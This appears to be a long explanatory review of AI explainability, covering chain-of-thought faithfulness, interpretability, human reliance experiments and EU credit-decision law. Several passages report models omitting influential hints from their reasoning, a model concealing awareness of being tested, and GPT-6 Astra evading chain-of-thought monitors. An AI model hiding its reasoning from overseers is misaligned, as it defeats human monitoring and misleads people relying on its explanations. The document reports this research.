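Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that it is faithful. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

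Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints written in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. The rate also depended on the kind of hint and the method of counting. One method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

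| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's row shows how much the definition of acknowledgement matters. A passing phrase such as "the professor believes" counts as acknowledgement in the phrase search even if the reasoning then gives a different reason for the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. No single percentage captures a language model's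 faithfulness, but every version of the test has produced rates well below 100%.

Most users see the final response rather than the reasoning, and models acknowledge the hint even less often in the response. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The response format would account for part of the gap, since the prompt asked for a single option and a short response has less room for a keyword. Either way, a customer who reads only the response would usually not learn about the hint.

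#### Hints that arrive by other routes

A bank's model would be more likely to be influenced by an email or file it had retrieved than by a professor's tip in the question itself. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested cues in both locations on 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and was given a cue to the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

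Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. Every model recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably raise the rates. A second judge gave higher rates for all 15 models, but both patterns held.

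#### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hints are convenient because the researcher knows the cause in advance, but a method that does well on hints can do poorly elsewhere. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints and by 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They instead searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

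When explaining a piece of code with a function that picks a random number, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers then renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, and the error occurred once in 30, which showed that the names had been causing it. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". It kept the story comic when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Causes like these are hard to guess, and Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in reasoning models whose cause was not easy to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

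### When the task needs the reasoning

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. In the hint test, the model can take the answer from the hint, so it does not need the reasoning it writes. But when a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write at least some of the steps it relies on. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They were concerned with catching misbehaviour, which requires only enough of the reasoning for a monitor to notice a dangerous plan.

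An experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the distinction. It compared models' reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue to the answer, and examined how many of the written steps affected the outcome. With the cue, the models wrote about as many steps, but far fewer affected the outcome. The exceptions were five questions on which the model resisted the cue, and its reasoning looked much the same as it did without the cue. Reasoning that looks similar on the page can therefore differ greatly in how much it affects the outcome.

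This defence weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their chains of thought as a safeguard. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often overall. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and did much better than GPT-5.5 on tasks that take several steps in sequence.

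A current model can easily compare an applicant's income with their debts, so it could probably decide on a loan without any written reasoning and still add respectable reasons. The argument that difficult tasks require written reasoning is therefore more useful for monitoring a model for elaborate cyberattacks than for telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

A chain of thought is also better evidence that a factor influenced a decision than that it didn't. If the model's chain of thought includes an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal, the bank has good reason to investigate, but it learns little about whether the postcode mattered if the chain of thought omits it.

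### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text, instead of its stated reasons. The activations at each layer form a long list, h. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction, v, which is another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives v·h, a measure of how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can find v from labelled examples, as in the test for stripes in zebra pictures. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

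A direction that tracks a concept may still not affect the answer, so the next step is to change the layer's numbers, h, along that direction and see how the output changes. If the direction v has length 1, replacing h with h − (v·h)v removes the concept, and replacing it with h + αv strengthens the concept by α. For example, if a layer has only two numbers, h = (5, 10), and v = (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Removing the concept leaves (−1.6, 1.2), where its strength is zero, and the network computes its output from those numbers instead. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction had some causal role.

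Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions in a set correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to the attention mechanism, through which a network draws information from earlier parts of the text. Directions that detected harm interacted with one associated with refusal, and together they steered attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal direction alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The result is preliminary and concerns very simple questions, but reading the model's answers alone could not have established it.

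### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known comparison of a model's stated reasons with its internals comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 when it answers straight away. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable imitation and mapped which internal directions affect which others on the way to the output. They then tested the map by suppressing directions in the original network.

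They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers had traced. This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums favoured whatever computation gave the right totals, while the explanation came from text in which people describe carrying the one. The same could happen with loan decisions, since textbooks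 and refusal letters contain plenty of explanations for a model to imitate.

The trace is incomplete too. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the total computation. The trace may therefore omit an important influence. Anthropic also said that a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with its attachments can run to thousands.

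### Translating activations into words

Newer tools try to save people those hours by turning activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't write this. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. This was necessary because the descriptions, though fluent, come from a model that is itself a black box and was rewarded only for accurate reconstruction, not for truth.

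Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its everyday behaviour. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the concept involved in the edit and the behaviour, but the descriptions from natural language autoencoders stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

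The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into the model. The new test also excluded methods that alter activations, since these come close to running the experiment itself. The finding is therefore evidence against reading activations as a general way to explain behaviour, but not against the approach that Goel and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues had a more hopeful result when they trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The predictions also improved on new kinds of prompt, though training the models to explain the behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

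### What researchers expect of internal analysis

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for its interpretability work, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to understand these mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, where the important question is often what the model was internally representing when it acted. Google DeepMind's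 team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

Some researchers still have ambitious goals for internal analysis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. On this view, which Cammarata offers as a working hypothesis, people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. But someone who knows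 what each neuron responds to must still work out how a vast number of them combined to produce a single decision, such as refusing a loan.

### Who can use these explanations

Internal analysis requires access to a model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can get it for models with downloadable weights. A bank that pays to send text to someone else's model usually gets only text back. The developer's researchers, and any outside reviewers the developer lets in, are therefore best placed to use the method.

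Internal analysis probably can't persuade a lay person directly. Suppose an analyst tells the refused applicant that removing the direction for "neighbourhood" from layer 40 left the recommendation unchanged. The applicant can't check that the direction represents neighbourhood, that the model has no other way to represent it, or that anyone ran the test. If they accept the decision, they will do so because they trust the analyst, much as patients accept a laboratory result. People can read a written reason without an analyst's help, and they may accept it whether or not it is faithful, though experiments are needed to test this.

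For a single decision, the bank can again change the input and rerun the model, which requires no access to activations. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one rerun isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses to each prompt. The bank could do the same for the original application and for a copy with a different postcode, then compare the refusal rates. It would have to change everything in the copy that reveals the original postcode, including the address on the payslips, or the comparison could miss part of the effect.

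## Experiments with people who receive a model's advice

A loan officer who gets a model's recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. To test whether an explanation improves that decision, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that made officers follow bad advice as readily as good advice would look like a success.

### How the experiments work

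Researchers start with cases whose right answers they know, such as old loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. In the fullest design, they randomly assign participants to three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the model's advice, and the last sees the advice with an explanation. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. Some experiments leave out the group that decides alone. Others ask participants to answer before they see the advice and then let them change their answers, which shows when the advice changed someone's mind.

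Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire, reliance by how often participants' decisions match the advice, and accuracy by how often the decisions are right. An explanation can raise reliance without raising accuracy. Suppose loan officers judge 100 applications with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 64 | 68 |
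| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| All advice followed | 72 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

With the explanation, the officers follow eight more recommendations, but four of these are right and four are wrong, so accuracy stays at 76%. In general,

change in accuracy = p × Δr − (1 − p) × Δw

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, Δr is the change in how often people follow right advice, and Δw is the change in how often they follow wrong advice. In the example, this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points.

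If the model were right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by 3.75 points because the model would give much less wrong advice, even though the officers would be no better at spotting its errors. An explanation that only makes people more compliant can therefore look helpful when the model is much more accurate than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations brought people's performance closer to the model's, but in all eight the model would have done better alone. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy by themselves and 75% with the model's help, while the model's own accuracy was 87%.

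### Stated trust

Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). The paper's abstract describes the correlation as moderate, but it is weak by the scale given in the text.

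A correlation that pools randomised comparisons with surveys taken at one moment can't show that explanations cause trust. When people rate both their understanding of a system and their trust in it, the ratings may rise together because people who already trust the system feel that they understand it, or because a third factor, such as a well-made interface, raises both. Random assignment would rule out these possibilities, but the pooled correlation doesn't separate the two designs.

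The average may also be a poor guide to any particular system. About 78% of the variation among the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, and the estimated spread implies true correlations from roughly zero to nearly 0.4. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that displayed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to increase their trust, which came largely from the belief that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool.

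In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed explanations of a model's predictions to 39 nurses and physicians and asked whether their trust had changed. The model predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians reported more trust and better understanding after seeing attributions, counterfactuals and rules, and attributions had the clearest effect. But the model rated all five patients in the study as high-risk, and a clinical expert had confirmed that they looked it. The clinicians never saw an obviously wrong prediction, so they might have trusted one just as much. The study did not measure accuracy or reliance.

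Explanations can raise trust in a model that doesn't deserve it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model's actual rules, which used race and gender, 9% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw a misleading explanation of the same model. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Six other participants could explore several explanations of the model instead of reading a single one, and only one person in that group trusted it.

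### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people when following the model blindly would gain them nothing. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone. On the review tasks, they also paid a bonus that no one could earn just by following the model.

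The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, chosen by LIME in some groups and by one of the researchers in others. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%, but people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were added, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, as in the loan officers'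 table.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the model's second most likely answer, either every time or only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting a recommendation improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right answer.

People were poor judges of how much a model's assistance helped them. In a task using beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a researcher rated the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better. The highlights also did not faithfully explain the model's predictions, because the researcher chose them without reference to how the model worked.

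Persuasive explanations may mislead even experienced people. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article by Wright (2026), describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The most encouraging results come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on realistic versions of their own work. At a Siemens factory, workers from one shift each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects such as missing components. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the model's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen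 half also saw a heatmap.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of defective products that workers caught and the share of faultless products that they passed. Someone guessing at random would average 50%, however rare defects are.

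The workers followed more of the model's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and they took no longer, at about five seconds a picture. The model alone scored 95.6%, so following it more often could account for much of the rise in the workers' accuracy, but it can't explain why they caught more of the model's mistakes.

The radiologists' gain was different because they followed more right predictions but overruled somewhat fewer wrong ones. They too became more compliant. By the formula above, this trade-off raises ordinary accuracy if the model is right more than about 42% of the time. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, so the trade-off helped. The heatmaps improved the radiologists' performance by reducing false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary tests. They did not help the radiologists find more lesions, since both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays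 that had them. The same heatmaps could do harm with a worse model.

### When advice is cheap to check

Mixed results are normal in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Explanations and other interventions had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, but explanations can also fail with experts, as they did with the radiologists, who overruled fewer of the model's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues did not have an easier comparison group, since their participants also saw a score that indicated how certain the model was.

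A better account is that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs a loan officer €50 and that the officer thinks 20% of recommendations are wrong. A check that always finds the error is then worth €10. If the check requires reading that takes €12 worth of the officer's time, the officer will skip it. An explanation that points to the relevant line of a payslip might cut that to €2, which makes checking worthwhile and should reduce over-reliance. An explanation that merely sounds sensible leaves the officer with the same €12 of reading and may lower their estimate of the error rate to 5%. A check would then seem worth only €2.50, so over-reliance should increase.

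The factory heatmaps fit the first description, because every worker had a picture of a faultless product next to the one under inspection and could quickly compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on that picture. A radiologist can find the highlighted part of an X-ray just as quickly, but still has to judge whether the shadow there is a lesion. The written arguments for the logic questions were even harder to check, since a reader had to work through the question to find the flaw.

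In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explaining the model's recommended answer on book reviews improved people's performance by 5% when the model was wrong, but reduced it on the other two tasks. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on those reviews without help. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing clear mistakes.

#### Evidence on the same screen

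In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and two documents that participants could open and compare with the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

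Explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the model's verdicts. Without an explanation, people relied on 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they relied on 76% and 39%. They reported using the documents in 68% of decisions, more than any other source. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier research that supplied links to outside pages, people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

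The explanations did reduce how much people checked. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received written explanations. People who saw explanations made decisions of similar quality, so they may have found what they needed in them, but checking less would be risky if an explanation misdescribed a document. Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so the experiment can't establish that having the documents on screen kept explanations from increasing over-reliance.

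Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar shift with eye-tracking glasses in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They asked 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers who plan shifts, to accept or decline six suggested changes to a schedule. The staff accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%.

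Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. Planners may instead have checked less than they should have. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it didn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones. Many participants misread a different aid, shaded bands showing the uncertainty in forecasts of staffing needs, and average confidence in their own decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. A percentage next to a recommendation, as in the review tasks, is easier to read than a band on a chart.

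#### A visible flaw that did not help

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to see a model's diagnostic predictions with or without image-based explanations. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Compared with the clinicians' accuracy without a model, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased predictions. The researchers reported that explanations did not mitigate this harm.

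According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Noticing this flaw would seem to take a clinician almost no effort.

Perhaps the clinicians did not know how to read the highlighting, or assumed that the model had found something they had missed. Even a clinician who read it correctly would have learned only that the model's reason was bad, and would still have had to make the diagnosis. The Siemens heatmaps, by contrast, let workers check the model's answer by looking for a defect at the marked spot. So the account should be narrowed to say that an explanation helps if it makes the model's answer easy to check. A faithful explanation of bad reasoning may be more useful to an engineer who can repair the model than to a clinician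 who needs to make a diagnosis.

None of these experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and models, so the account is a reasonable interpretation of the results but not established.

### Explanations in conversation

Letting people ask questions may help when a single chart or sentence doesn't explain enough. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some also had explanation tools, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals, and a way to alter the application and rerun the model. They used the tools through a dashboard, a scripted chat or a chat with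 a language model.

The table gives average results. To separate useful reliance from over-reliance, its last two columns show the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right and the share of right first answers that they kept when the advice was wrong.

| Besides the advice | Final agreement with advice | Accuracy | Corrected a wrong answer | Kept a right answer |
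|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Language model chat | 89% | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every form of explanation increased agreement with the model's advice, but none significantly increased accuracy. Over-reliance was worst in the group that used the language model chat, where people almost always gave up correct answers after receiving wrong advice. This group also scored lowest on a test of which features mattered to the model, although it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group without explanations. A second scripted chat, designed to make people evaluate the advice, gave results much like the first.

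He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something better than they do. Fluent conversation may strengthen it. The tools also answered questions about the model, but the participants needed to know about the applicant. Each participant received only three wrong recommendations, so the last column is weak evidence about any individual, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large for groups of about 60 people.

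### Clinicians react differently

Averages can also hide opposite responses among individuals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. The average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The final reduction was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for part of any improvement.

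One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with the explanations than without them. Age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve, which is more encouraging than the usefulness ratings in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. But a hospital could not use these reports to decide in advance who should see explanations, because clinicians gave them only after seeing the explanations.

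The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, though that change could be chance. Some found the explanations confusing, or noticed that the model did not judge images as a clinician would. That may be a reasonable ground for losing trust, but this model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by relying on it more. Nicolson and colleagues point out that clinicians aren't trained to estimate age by eye and normally take measurements instead.

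### People who choose not to look

All of these experiments showed people the explanation or required them to use it. In practice, a loan officer may have to click a button to see one. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied whether people want to see explanations. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers. They considered pairs of unemployed applicants for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. In each pair, a model rated one applicant low-risk and the other high-risk.

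The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they could. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the ratings and less willing to see the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race or gender. In one version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment.

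Participants had a financial reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations showed that the model penalised women or applicants who were not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Chan says the behaviour is consistent with wilful ignorance. A bank that pays its loan officers based on repayment and offers explanations only on request may therefore get few complaints about bias, even if the explanations are accurate and would reveal it.

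People can also neglect explanations when they have no reason to avoid them. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that the model had labelled high-risk, perhaps because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they now had a reason to disregard the label. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they were guided through how the two pieces of information fitted together.

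## People subject to automated decisions: legal rights and experiments

A loan officer who doubts a model's recommendation can overrule it, but the applicant can only accept the result, try to do better next time, or challenge it. To challenge it, the applicant needs some idea of how the model reached it. EU law now gives many people a right to an explanation for this purpose. The leading case on what the explanation must contain arose from a phone contract worth ten euros a month.

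### A refused phone contract

The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer called CK in the court papers. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak for a payment of €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

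In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found against the agency. The agency had given CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused, saying that the agency had already complied, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the decision. CK then challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court.

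That court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest

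There was good reason to check, because the information the agency had given CK showed a very good credit standing, yet the phone company had turned her down for a poor one. The Vienna court feared that if no one could verify an explanation, a company could give a false one and the right would be worthless. In 2022 it referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

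### What the company must explain

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, even if its model is complicated. The Court based this right on another part of the GDPR, Article 22(3), which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and give their own point of view. They cannot do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

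Given this purpose, a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Much of the expert's list would therefore fail as an explanation for CK, although it would be useful to someone checking the agency's work.

The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell its refused loan applicant that low debt would have led to an approval. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement would be enough for CK.

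It could at least have helped her challenge the decision. Suppose a different address would have changed her score. She probably wouldn't have moved house to get a phone contract, but she could have argued that her address was weak evidence of whether she could pay €10 a month.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that, before the Court's ruling, an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, which describe how a system treats people in general, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. That position is hard to maintain now that the Court has ruled that the explanation must relate to the result in the specific case.

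A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

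The agency must explain what it "actually applied", so a plausible account that doesn't match the calculation would break the law. But the Court did not set out any way for CK to test the account herself. She could in principle check a formula, though few people would be able to. A statement of what result different data would have produced is much easier to read, but she would have to run the agency's model to confirm it. An authority or court with access to the model could run it on changed data, so in practice CK depends on one of them being willing to.

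### Who is owed an explanation

The right under the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. This could have left a large gap, because the agency that calculates a credit score usually doesn't decide on the loan or contract. The agency could say it had only estimated a probability, and the lender could say its staff had made the decision. The Court closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

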